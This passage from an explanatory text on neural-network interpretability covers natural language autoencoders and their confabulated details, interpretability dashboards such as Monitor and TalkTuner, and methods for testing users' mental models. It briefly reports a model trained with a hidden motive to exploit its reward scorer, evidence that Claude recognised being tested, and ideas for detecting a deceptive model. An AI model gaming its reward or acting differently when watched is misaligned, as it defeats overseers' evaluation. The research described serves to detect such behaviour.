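In the most convincing case for NLAs, the explanations led to something the team could check outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the explanations described the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. These references appeared before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne".

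The team then counted references to languages in the explanations for five conversations, which had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. References to the language of the coming reply appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" language from weak hints. It could have learned this from training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. The team searched the training data and found such examples. The explanations didn't have to be right in every detail, because the team used them only to decide where to look.

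A more controlled test used a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive, which was to exploit known biases in the system that scores its replies. An automated investigator had to find this motive without access to the training data. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer of the same model never mentioned the scoring system, though they did mention individual biases.

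### What the explanations get wrong

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Haiku 4.5 split explanations into separate claims about the input text and check each claim against that text. Claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names, quotations or other details. Many of the false details were related to the text. For example, an explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included the title of a chronicle that the passage never mentions.

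The team also explained the last ten tokens of each text separately. Claims that appeared in several of these explanations were more likely to be true.

On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both patterns were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Writing quality fell steadily during training, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

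Results on other models were less encouraging. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported content increased as reconstruction improved. They also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in these NLAs' explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the text. Even so, a language model that saw only the explanation correctly answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the text.

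An explanation can identify the kind of sentence and still get its facts wrong. In one example, the source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives the singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly described a sentence that reveals someone's full name, but it gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

These percentages overstate the problem a little, because a claim can be right about the activation without any support in the text. The coming "rabbit", for example, was not in the text. The percentages are also based on a language model's judgments, not people's.

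### Identifying a vector without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than invented details. They imagine explaining a state as one that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right vector. In that case, deleting the part about softening bad news would not change the score, and neither would replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, as long as the new words didn't move the reconstruction. A good score shows that the text contains enough information to pick out the vector, but the text's account of what the vector does can still be false.

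The deletion results seem to count against this, since true claims helped the reconstruction more than false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that those claims were all about the input text, not about what the model was doing. They also think the results show that reconstruction improves as claims get closer to the truth. A false claim on the right topic moves the vector to nearly the right place, so it harms the reconstruction less than an unrelated one. They accept that the edit from "reward" to "penalty" affected the model's choice, but say the same result would follow if the vector acted like an extra instruction in the prompt rather than a belief.

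Dingeto tested how much individual claims affect the reconstruction, using the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. He changed each of 1,517 specific claims to a false alternative, and the reconstruction got noticeably worse for about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, the reconstruction score held up when he paraphrased the text and collapsed when he masked the content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on the general topic. Probes also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic. The verbalizer may therefore produce false details partly because the vector doesn't contain the real ones.

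*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested the two abilities separately, with a released NLA for the same model. It used the reconstructor to judge which explanation best fits a vector. The original explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. A language model then changed one claim at a time in the original, for instance "trademark" to "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

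Such a change has little effect on the judge because it barely increases the reconstruction's error. The reconstruction is already about 22 degrees away from the real vector, and changing one token moves it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. Angles this small combine roughly like distances on a flat map, so the new error is √(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees. The change adds only about 0.06 degrees, while an explanation of a different conversation adds about 24.

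However, Denamganaï had to assume that the original explanations were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of claims from the released NLA for this model were unsupported or contradicted. So in many of the comparisons, the "true" claim may also have been false, in which case there was no reason to expect it to produce a better reconstruction. The experiment supports the view that reconstruction depends very little on any single claim, but it is weaker evidence about how well reconstruction distinguishes true claims from false ones.

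Evidence also suggests that the text follows the vector closely in simple cases. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined activations from single words, as in king − man + woman, and gave the result to the released verbalizers. The word that completes the analogy, here "queen", appeared in 80% to 87% of the explanations, and the subtracted word almost never did. The verbalizer had never been given the answer, and the effect remained for analogies where the activation for "woman" alone would not have produced "queen". Verbalizers can therefore pick up quite specific content when the vector holds it, but this result again concerns which concept the vector represents and does not show what the model does with it.

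The difference matters most where researchers can't check the answer independently. According to Anthropic, the explanations suggest that Claude recognised it was being tested on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, or steered the model away from a representation of being tested, the measure fell or stayed about the same, as it should. Šekrst and Geld seem right to point out that a state that only tracks how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way. These experiments show that the measure tracks something related to testing, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

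### Changing the reward, or changing the model

Lek and colleagues blame part of the problem on the loss, which rewards an explanation only for improving the best single guess at the vector. Suppose the vector could equally well be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). An explanation that says "horizontal" rules out half of these, but the remaining two still average to (0, 0). The best possible expected loss, for vectors of length 1, is

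$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]\rVert$$

which is 2 with or without the explanation. The verbalizer gets no credit for useful information.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the explanation and a noisy copy of the vector, and trains it to remove the noise. If the original could be (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the noisy copy lies halfway between them, the word "horizontal" in the explanation identifies the original as (1, 0). The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise at many noise levels.

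| Model and method | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text | Writing defects per explanation | Classification questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, standard | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, standard | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
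| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA explanations are better written and about as informative, but most of their claims still lack support. The new reward makes explanations more useful for predicting the vector, though Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it can still reward unsupported wording.

Dingeto's method, RECAP, changes the target model instead. While the model trains, small linear classifiers read chosen facts from one of its layers, and their loss is added to the model's own:

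$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifiers}}$$

This pushes the model to keep those facts in a form that a probe can read. Dingeto first tried RECAP on small artificial texts with known facts. With ordinary training, every verbalizer and reconstructor pair developed private codes, which are false wording that the reconstructor learned to rely on. With RECAP, the codes disappeared, and new verbalizers stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time.

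On Pythia-160M, a small language model, RECAP brought only a partial improvement. When a new verbalizer claimed that one of the chosen words was in the text, it was right about 44% to 46% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. A separate probe did much better, ranking true claims above false ones 96.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% without RECAP. When Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, the probe still ranked the true words higher 95% of the time, while the ordinary model's probe did no better than chance.

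RECAP can't help with most existing models, because the classifiers have to be present during training. It covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and these become less readable within a few hundred steps if training continues without the classifiers. The model may also store a fact without using it. For the chosen facts, the probe is a better source than the text.

### Reading an explanation

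Anthropic's post is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which invites readers to treat an explanation as the model's own testimony. The post itself recommends reading for themes and confirming findings by other means. In practice, that could work as follows:

1. Get explanations for several neighbouring positions, and keep only what recurs.
2. Check every claim about the input against the input. Treat names, numbers and quotations as inventions until the text confirms them.
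3. Turn each claim about the model into a prediction, such as "changing this word won't change the language of the reply", and test it on the model.
4. Don't use the FVE as a truth score. It describes how well an NLA rebuilds vectors on average, and a false claim can leave it almost unchanged.
5. With a question-answering decoder, ask the same question in at least two wordings, and include some questions about activations for which the answer is known to be no.
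6. Don't read silence as absence. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the NLA flagged awareness of testing less often than the model wrote about it openly, partly because the team had sampled only 50 tokens from each long reply.

The explanation of the carrot couplet contains claims that call for different treatment:

| Claim in the explanation | What a reader should do with it |
|---|---|
| The text is playful verse about an animal | Accept it as a theme, since it fits the prompt |
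| The text has the heading "Foolish poetry!" | Reject it, since the prompt has no such heading |
| The next line will probably involve a rabbit | Test it by editing the explanation and steering |
| The verse is setting up a joke | Leave it open, since the rhyme experiment didn't test it |

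## Designing the display people use

Researchers can collect exemplars, descriptions and measured effects for every unit in a layer, but nobody has time to read them all, so a designer has to choose which few to show. A display can therefore mislead people even if everything on it is true, for instance by showing ten active units and leaving out the one that determines the answer.

The right display depends on the reader. An engineer who wants to know why a model keeps making a mistake can spend an afternoon on it, and needs exemplars, raw activations and a way to run tests. Someone who asks a chatbot for travel advice will glance at a display for a second or two, and needs a handful of readings in everyday words, all of which affect the advice.

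### Fitting a layer on the screen

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) presents displays for the image classifier GoogLeNet. For each picture, a GoogLeNet layer produces one activation per channel at every position, which adds up to tens of thousands of numbers.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" introduces a "semantic dictionary" that replaces each channel's index with a synthetic image made by feature visualization and sorts the images by activation. The reader sees a floppy ear instead of a channel number. It uses images rather than words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors that respond to ears of different droopiness and length, and the label "floppy ear" would hide these differences. Borowski and colleagues later found that people predicted this network's activations better from photographs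 than from synthetic images, so a designer could put photographs in the same places.

Pictures make the units easier to recognise, but there are still too many units. Olah and colleagues reduce the number by grouping activations that rise and fall together.

| Position | Long fur | Brown | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Back | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lawn | 0 | 0 | 3 |

"Long fur" is always twice "brown" here, so two groups can replace the three channels. One has the pattern (2, 1, 0), with a strength of 2 at the ear and 1 at the back. The other has the pattern (0, 0, 3), with a strength of 1 at the lawn. Together they reproduce all nine numbers. The general method, non-negative matrix factorization, looks for

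$$A \approx SC$$

where A is the table of activations, S holds each group's strength at each position, C holds each group's pattern across channels, and neither S nor C has negative entries.

Real activations rarely fit into groups this neatly. If the dog's back were black, its row would be (2, 0, 0), and two groups could no longer reproduce the table exactly. The display might then show the whole dog as "long brown fur". Olah and colleagues accept that any grouping loses information in exchange for a display small enough for people to take in.

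The groups also have to be recomputed for every image. That is fine for someone investigating a single image, but people who use the display every day can't learn what a group means and apply it to the next image. Fixed units, such as SAE features, suit daily users better, even if the display has to show more units.

### Which units come first

Most people look at the top of a list and skip the rest, so ranking matters as much as grouping. The made-up units below are all active on a photograph that a network classifies as a Labrador.

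| Unit | Activation | Highest activation in the dataset | Share of its highest | Slope of the Labrador score | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 8 | 40 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Collar | 2.7 | 3 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Floppy ear | 4 | 8 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 |

"Grass" comes first by activation, but 8 is a low value for that unit. "Collar" comes first by how close each unit is to its own maximum, which is a good way to find what is unusual about an input. "Floppy ear" comes first by estimated effect on the answer. Olah and colleagues calculate this effect, called attribution, as

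$$\text{effect}_i \approx a_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

where a_i is the unit's activation and the second factor is the slope, or how fast the output y rises as the activation rises.

A reader who wants to know why the network's output was "Labrador" needs the last ranking, but the slope only describes small changes. In the earlier example of two redundant fur units, their sum is well above the cap, so a small change to either makes no difference. Both slopes are therefore zero, and a ranking by attribution would put the only two units that matter at the bottom. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that many attribution methods are unreliable, though they trust them more between neighbouring layers. A display could use attribution to shortlist units and then measure the effect of removing them, alone and in groups.

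The article also proposes a standard for any such display: using it shouldn't lead people to false conclusions about the model. The article describes its own designs as speculative and doesn't test them on users.

### A page for each feature

Neuronpedia is an open-source platform for exploring the insides of AI models, best known for its pages on individual SAE features. A feature's page can show its description, its activations on real text, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and similar features. Users can test the feature on new text and use it to steer the model. Neuronpedia also hosts newer tools, including the J-lens and natural language autoencoders.

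A display that gives each feature its own web page suits researchers who already have a feature in mind and want to check it in several ways. Other people can look at the same evidence, as long as someone keeps the service running. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced another interface for reading and steering features, but the company has since retired it.

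Neuronpedia has a page for a feature in layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini described the feature as "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history", and the page also shows the note "No Scores". The note is accurate but easy to miss, and the description's wording doesn't indicate that nobody has scored it. A display could print unscored descriptions in grey or put "untested guess" in front of them.

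The same page gives the size of the text sample the exemplars come from, 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature active on one token in a million would be active about three times in that sample. Readers who know this will be less surprised when a rare feature behaves differently on new text.

Lists of tokens can also mislead readers. On the Neuronpedia page for a feature in layer 29, the tokens with the highest scores include "verses" (0.19), "verse" (0.17) and "(vs" (0.16), which have an obvious theme. The lowest-scoring tokens include "auer", "479" and "thousand", with scores from −0.16 to −0.14. These scores are almost as large in magnitude, but the tokens have no obvious theme, and a reader who expects both lists to have one may invent it.

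A search for one concept can return features from many layers. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes a Neuronpedia search for features that represent the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B. The search found candidates in every layer with a published SAE, from layer 3 to layer 27. Someone who steers with the first result may think they have found the only Eiffel Tower feature. Search results should list the candidates from different layers together, ideally with the measured effect of each.

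### Monitor and the number 9.11

People trying to explain a mistake usually don't know which unit to look up. Monitor, a tool the research organisation Transluce released in October 2024, lets them start from a conversation instead. It shows which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are strongly active, using the descriptions by Choi and colleagues, and groups neurons with similar descriptions into clusters. The user can switch a cluster off and see how the answer changes.

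Transluce's best-known example is a mistake in arithmetic. Asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, the model often answers 9.11. Steinhardt, in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, a talk about Transluce's tools, lists this among the puzzling behaviours that Monitor helped to investigate. The demonstration went like this:

1. Monitor showed clusters of active neurons with descriptions about dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses.
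2. These suggested an explanation. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 comes after 9.8.
3. The team switched off neurons in these clusters.
4. The model now answered that 9.8 is bigger.

Few people would have guessed Bible verses from a list of activations, so the clusters clearly helped. The switch then let the team test that guess. A commenter on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' announcement, used the same approach when Llama answered that "berry" contains no Rs. Monitor showed clusters about currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, Llama correctly counted two.

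Users can easily read too much into a corrected answer. The question about 9.8 has only two plausible answers, so any disturbance that changes the wrong answer produces the right one. Suppose a user tries switching off five clusters, one at a time, and each has a 20% chance of changing the answer just by disturbing the model. The chance that at least one appears to fix the mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The user would probably remember the cluster that seemed to work and forget the others.

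Another explanation of the same mistake, from *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), is the way models split numbers into tokens. They often split 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", and may then compare 11 with 9.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, studied the model that Monitor displays and found that the mistake depends on the prompt's format. The model was wrong when the question followed "Q:" and right when a plain version of the question ended in "Answer:". Copying one attention layer's output from the successful format into the other corrected the answer. Associations with dates or verses therefore can't fully explain the mistake, unless the format changes how much they affect the answer.

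Sandoval's evidence also has problems. He reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but the model always chose its most likely token, so the repetitions add almost nothing to a single trial. He tried five pairs of numbers, and the model clearly failed on only two. The repair worked on 9.8 and 9.11 but not on 10.9 and 10.11.

In another of his tests, the model compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both formats, even though 8.12 splits into tokens in the same way as 9.11 and looks just as much like a verse number. Neither the token split nor the resemblance to a verse number seems to be enough to cause the mistake. The association with September 11 does distinguish 9.11 from 8.12, so that part of Transluce's explanation fits better, although one pair of numbers is too little evidence to be sure.

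A Monitor user could test these explanations by changing the format, trying more pairs and asking which number is smaller. Comparing 9.8 with 9.91 would be especially helpful because the longer number is bigger in that pair. If switching off the clusters makes the model choose 9.8 again, the change has only made it favour the shorter number.

Few people will think to do all this while chatting, so the display could do some of it for them. Whenever a user switches off a cluster, the display could also switch off 20 random groups of the same size, one at a time, and show something like "The answer changed when this cluster was off. It also changed for 3 of the 20 random groups."

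### TalkTuner's conversations and probes

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a prototype display for people who know nothing about a neural network's internal units. During a conversation, it shows the chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change them. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta.

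The guesses come from linear probes, which are trained on labelled conversations. The team found no suitable set of real conversations, so it used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate them. A typical instruction was to write a conversation with a male user that reflected his gender. This produced 13,900 conversations, averaging 7.5 turns each. To check the labels, the team had GPT-4 guess the users' attributes from the text. The team dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations conflated gender identity with sexual orientation.

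For each attribute, the team trained reading probes and control probes on the residual stream. To train the reading probes, it added an unfinished reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the vector at its last token. It trained the control probes on the vector at the end of the user's message, just before the chatbot answers.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
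|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Conversations | 4,000 | 2,400 | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| GPT-4 agreed with the label | 88% | 93% | Not reported | 95% |
| Accuracy, reading probe | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy, control probe | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Steering success, reading probe | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Steering success, control probe | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

Garg found that a classifier that sees only the text of these role-plays does almost as well as the probes, which makes the probes' accuracies less impressive. Chen and colleagues argue that the probes aren't just picking up the text, because their accuracy generally rises in later layers. But later layers often make information from the input easier to read, so a probe that relies on wording could show the same rise.

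The steering results are better evidence that the chatbot uses something that lies along these directions. The team wrote 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. While the chatbot answered each question, they added a multiple of the probe's direction to its activations in layers 20 to 29. They did this once for each of two contrasting users, such as a man and a woman. GPT-4 then judged which answer was meant for which user, and random guessing would be right half the time.

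TalkTuner's control probes steered better than its reading probes but were slightly worse at reading, so a designer can't assume that the best probe for a display is also the best for a control. The two kinds of probe also have different directions, so TalkTuner's controls don't simply raise or lower the quantity displayed.

### The screen and the study

TalkTuner puts the chat on the right and the four attributes on the left. For each attribute, it shows only the most likely category, with a percentage, and users can click to see the others. All four attributes start as "unknown", so people don't see a guess before there is any basis for one. Users can also pin a category at 100% or 0% with arrows. The chatbot then writes a new answer, and a notice appears saying that the answer has changed.

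The percentages could confuse people. An unpinned 90% is a probe's output, based on role-plays, and may not mean that the guess is right nine times in ten. A pinned 100% is a setting the user chose, not a measurement, so the two should look different on the screen.

Nineteen people tried the system while thinking aloud. They asked for advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a friend's birthday, using a plain chatbot for one task, the display without controls for another and the full system for the third. The team compared the displayed attributes with what participants had said about themselves, except for socioeconomic status, which the team hadn't asked about.

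After six turns, TalkTuner's display was right 78% of the time on average. All 19 participants were adults with at least a college degree, and 11 were women. A display that always showed "adult", "college and beyond" and "female" would have been right about education for everyone, about age for everyone under 65, and about gender for 58%. If nobody was over 64, that is an average of 86%. TalkTuner had no advance information about the participants, so the 78% still has some value, but a group this uniform can't show how well the display distinguishes between different kinds of people.

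Across all turns, the display was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. These groups are small, but some of the women said they were frustrated at being misread. A display that is wrong more often for one group also gives that group more to correct.

### Wrong about the user, right about the chatbot

One man asked about an outfit without mentioning his gender and got suggestions for dresses. The display showed "female", which was wrong about him but correctly explained the suggestions. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this.

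This is the study's most instructive result because it distinguishes whether a reading accurately describes the user from whether it accurately describes how the chatbot treats the user.

| Display shows | User | Chatbot suggests | Where the mistake is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | Man | Dresses | In the chatbot's guess, which the display reports correctly |
| Female | Man | Suits | Probably in the display |
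| Male | Man | Dresses | In the display, or the suggestion has nothing to do with gender |

The 78% figure counts the first case as a failure and the third as a success. For a person trying to understand the chatbot, those labels should be reversed. To measure the second kind of accuracy, researchers would have to compare readings with the chatbot's answers, for instance by checking whether an unpinned reading of "female" goes with answers that people judge to be meant for a woman. The study includes examples of such matches but no rate.

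Clearer wording on the screen could prevent much of the confusion. "Gender: female" sounds like a claim about the user, so the display could instead say "The chatbot is answering as if you were a woman." That label describes the chatbot's behavior, and the user can check it against the answers.

### Biases that users found

Nearly half the participants discovered biased answers, mostly by changing a setting and asking again. One had planned a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and the chatbot cut it to eight days when he lowered the socioeconomic status setting. Another got much shorter answers after changing the education or status setting. Three got more detailed answers when they set the gender to male. In the team's own tests, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the team set the user's status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

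Chen and colleagues had not expected some of these biases, which is a good reason to let people intervene. But a pinned setting may push the activations further than any real conversation does, so the chatbot might treat an actual low-income user less crudely. Users also compared single answers, which can differ for other reasons. Each discovery is worth repeating without steering, by adding a sentence about the user's income to the prompt and comparing many answers.

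The display could raise or lower people's trust in the chatbot. Ten participants linked their trust to the accuracy of its guesses about them. This is understandable but unreliable, since a chatbot can guess someone's age correctly and still plan a trip badly. Discovering stereotypes often lowered trust, and one woman was sad to learn that she got better answers when the setting was "male".

The study mostly measured attitudes and experience. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their desire to see the chatbot's guesses at 6.11 on average and their desire for the controls at 6.00. Seven said the display made the chatbot more transparent, seven worried about privacy, and five found it uncomfortable to see the guesses. The team didn't test whether participants had become better at predicting the chatbot's answers. Participants were also unusually well educated, and most had a background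 in science or technology.

### Showing the chatbot's own traits

Later displays describe the chatbot instead of the user. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built one for people who write their own system prompts, the standing instructions that give a chatbot its personality. Before the user starts chatting, it predicts eight traits, including empathy, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity.

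For each trait, the team had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be compassionate or detached. They subtracted the average activation vector under one instruction from the average under the other to get a direction, then scored each new system prompt by projecting its activation vector onto that direction. The display shows this score as a percentage of the highest score the team could get from prompts written to be as extreme as possible. If a prompt scores 3 for empathy and the highest score is 6, the display shows 50% for "empathetic". This percentage only compares the prompt with the most extreme prompts in the team's collection, but a reader could easily take it to mean that half of the replies will be empathetic.

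The display is a ring of wedges, with longer wedges for stronger traits. Some of the eight trait scores are less reliable than others, but the display doesn't show this. To check the scores, the team asked for system prompts that expressed each trait at a level from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but only about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination, which are among the traits users would most want a warning about. Blurring the wedges for those two would at least show that their scores are less certain.

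In a controlled study of eighty people, those who saw the display trusted their chatbot more but didn't revise their prompts any more often than the others. Participants had also predicted their chatbot's traits, and their predictions differed from the display's scores on 11 of 15 traits. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge chatbots, but the comparison can't establish that because it used the scores rather than the chatbots' actual behaviour, and some of the errors may be in the scores. It also can't show whether the display helps, because participants made their predictions before anyone had seen it. The increase in trust is a little worrying without evidence that the display is accurate.

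*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration to LLM Behavioral Drift* (2026) tracks the chatbot's traits over a whole conversation and comes closer to testing whether people's expectations match its behaviour.

### Letting the model explain itself

Every display described so far gives all readers the same evidence and leaves them to interpret it. Kim and colleagues instead propose agentic interpretability, in which a language model teaches people about itself in conversation. To qualify, the model must offer help without waiting for the right question, continue over several turns, and learn what the person knows and misunderstands.

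Such a model could explain the fur unit to a reader who has already settled on "dogs". On a fixed page, that reader could miss a Persian cat in the third row. If the reader kept saying "dogs", a model that taught well would point out the cat and prompt them to find what it has in common with the other images. Kim and colleagues suggest something similar for chess, where a model could identify which ideas a player already understands and design puzzles that lead to an unfamiliar one.

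Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may never reach some important behaviour, so it is a poor way to get a complete explanation. They also note that the person's replies are part of the method, which makes experiments hard to control or repeat. Two people who have had different conversations have no common record to discuss, although the model could write a summary at the end. For high-stakes uses, such as looking for deception, they recommend examining the model's internals directly.

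An honest model can also be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues say models understand little about why they do well on some tasks and badly on others. Chen and colleagues made a dashboard partly because language models tend to give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. Tailoring explanations to the reader could make this worse, because a false explanation is more persuasive when it matches what the reader already believes.

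TalkTuner points to another danger. A chatbot that gives shorter answers to people it classifies as less educated may also give them shorter explanations of itself, even though they might need longer ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that what a model infers about the user can change its behaviour in unwanted ways.

To partly address deception, they suggest questioning the model while researchers alter its internals. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers can measure, which should be difficult. They haven't tested this idea. Even if it worked, an inconsistent story wouldn't prove deception, because a confused model would give one too, and a consistent story could still be false.

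The method would be more convincing if the model first had to predict what switching off neurons would do. For example, researchers could ask it whether it will still call 9.11 bigger with the Bible-verse neurons off, and ask the same question about a random group of neurons. If its predictions are no better than guesses, readers shouldn't rely on its explanation of the mistake, however clear it sounds.

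## Testing whether people's mental models are accurate

A true explanation on a well-designed display can still leave a reader with false beliefs. Researchers can test for this by having readers predict what the network will do and comparing their predictions with what it does.

Researchers who explain units seldom test whether people's mental models are accurate. According to Feldhus and Kopf, when studies involve people, researchers most often ask them to rate whether a description plausibly summarizes the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. Even these studies are less common here than in related fields, and Feldhus and Kopf suggest two reasons: it is difficult and expensive to establish what a polysemantic unit does, and the field has mostly written its explanations for experts who debug models.

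### Feeling that one understands

People's ratings of their own understanding are easy to collect but unreliable. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of these devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, for procedures and film plots, so the participants weren't just overconfident about everything.

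People overestimated their understanding most for devices with many visible parts. They may have mistaken seeing the parts for knowing how the parts work together. Displaying a network's units could easily have the same effect, because it makes hidden parts visible. A row of units labelled "snow", "mountain" and "tree" can feel like an explanation of how a network recognises ski resorts, although it leaves out every step between the units and the answer.

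Technical training doesn't prevent such mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two popular tools that chart how much each input, such as a person's age, contributes to a model's prediction. They also surveyed 197 data scientists. Participants tended to trust the tools too much, and few could correctly describe what the charts showed.

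Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people to rate explanations and to predict, with and without them, the output of classifiers for film reviews and for tables of facts about people. Of the five explanation methods, only one clearly improved predictions on new inputs, and only for the tables. Another helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. People's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them.

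These classifiers were small by today's standards, and the explanations covered inputs and outputs rather than internal units. But the gap between ratings and predictions has also appeared in work on units. For example, participants in Colin and colleagues' study were most confident about the features they located worst.

### How to run a prediction test

A study of whether an explanation gives people an accurate mental model could go like this:

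1. Write down what people should be able to predict. "Will this unit be active on this passage?" tests a different belief from "Will the answer change if we set this unit to zero?"
2. Choose units at random from the whole layer or dictionary, and report how many of them had no usable explanation.
3. Set aside test inputs that played no part in producing the explanations. Include near misses and moderate activations as well as extremes.
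4. Test everyone before they see any explanation.
5. Divide people into three groups at random, and show all of them the same practice inputs with the correct answers. Give one group the explanation as well, and give another group a wrong explanation that sounds just as plausible. The last group gets only the practice inputs.
6. Test everyone again on new inputs, and ask how sure they are of each answer.

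Half the participants should take the two sets of test questions in the opposite order. Otherwise, an easier second set would look like learning.

Some invented results show what the extra groups are for.

| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice only | 55% | 62% | 7 points |
| Practice and a wrong description | 55% | 58% | 3 points |
| Practice and the real description | 55% | 74% | 19 points |

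The real description adds 12 points, because people who read it gain 19 and practice alone produces 7 of those. A study that tested only these people would report the full 19. People given the wrong description score 4 points lower than people who only practice, which suggests that they relied on what they read. If the wrong description had helped as much as the real one, the test would probably have been so easy that it couldn't distinguish between them.

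A wrong description that is close to the right one is a better check of whether the test questions are precise enough. For the fur unit, "cars" would fail on almost any test, while "dogs" would fail only on a test that includes Persian cats, fur hats or hairless dogs.

People can predict a network's output without understanding the network. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, someone who knows the subject but nothing about the model can predict 90% of its answers by giving the correct answer each time. Hase and Bansal avoided this problem by using equal numbers of inputs that the classifier got right and wrong. In their tests on new inputs, they also removed the explanations, because an explanation of an answer can reveal the answer.

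Confidence matters because an accurate mental model includes a sense of where it stops working. One common measure is the Brier score:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2$$

Here c is the probability a person gives that their answer is right, and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who always claims to be 90% sure but is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. They would also score 0.25 if they always claimed to be 50% sure, and 0.21 if they always claimed 70%.

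### How many answers and how many units

Suppose researchers expect 70% correct answers without an explanation and 80% with one. The usual approximation for the number of answers each group needs is
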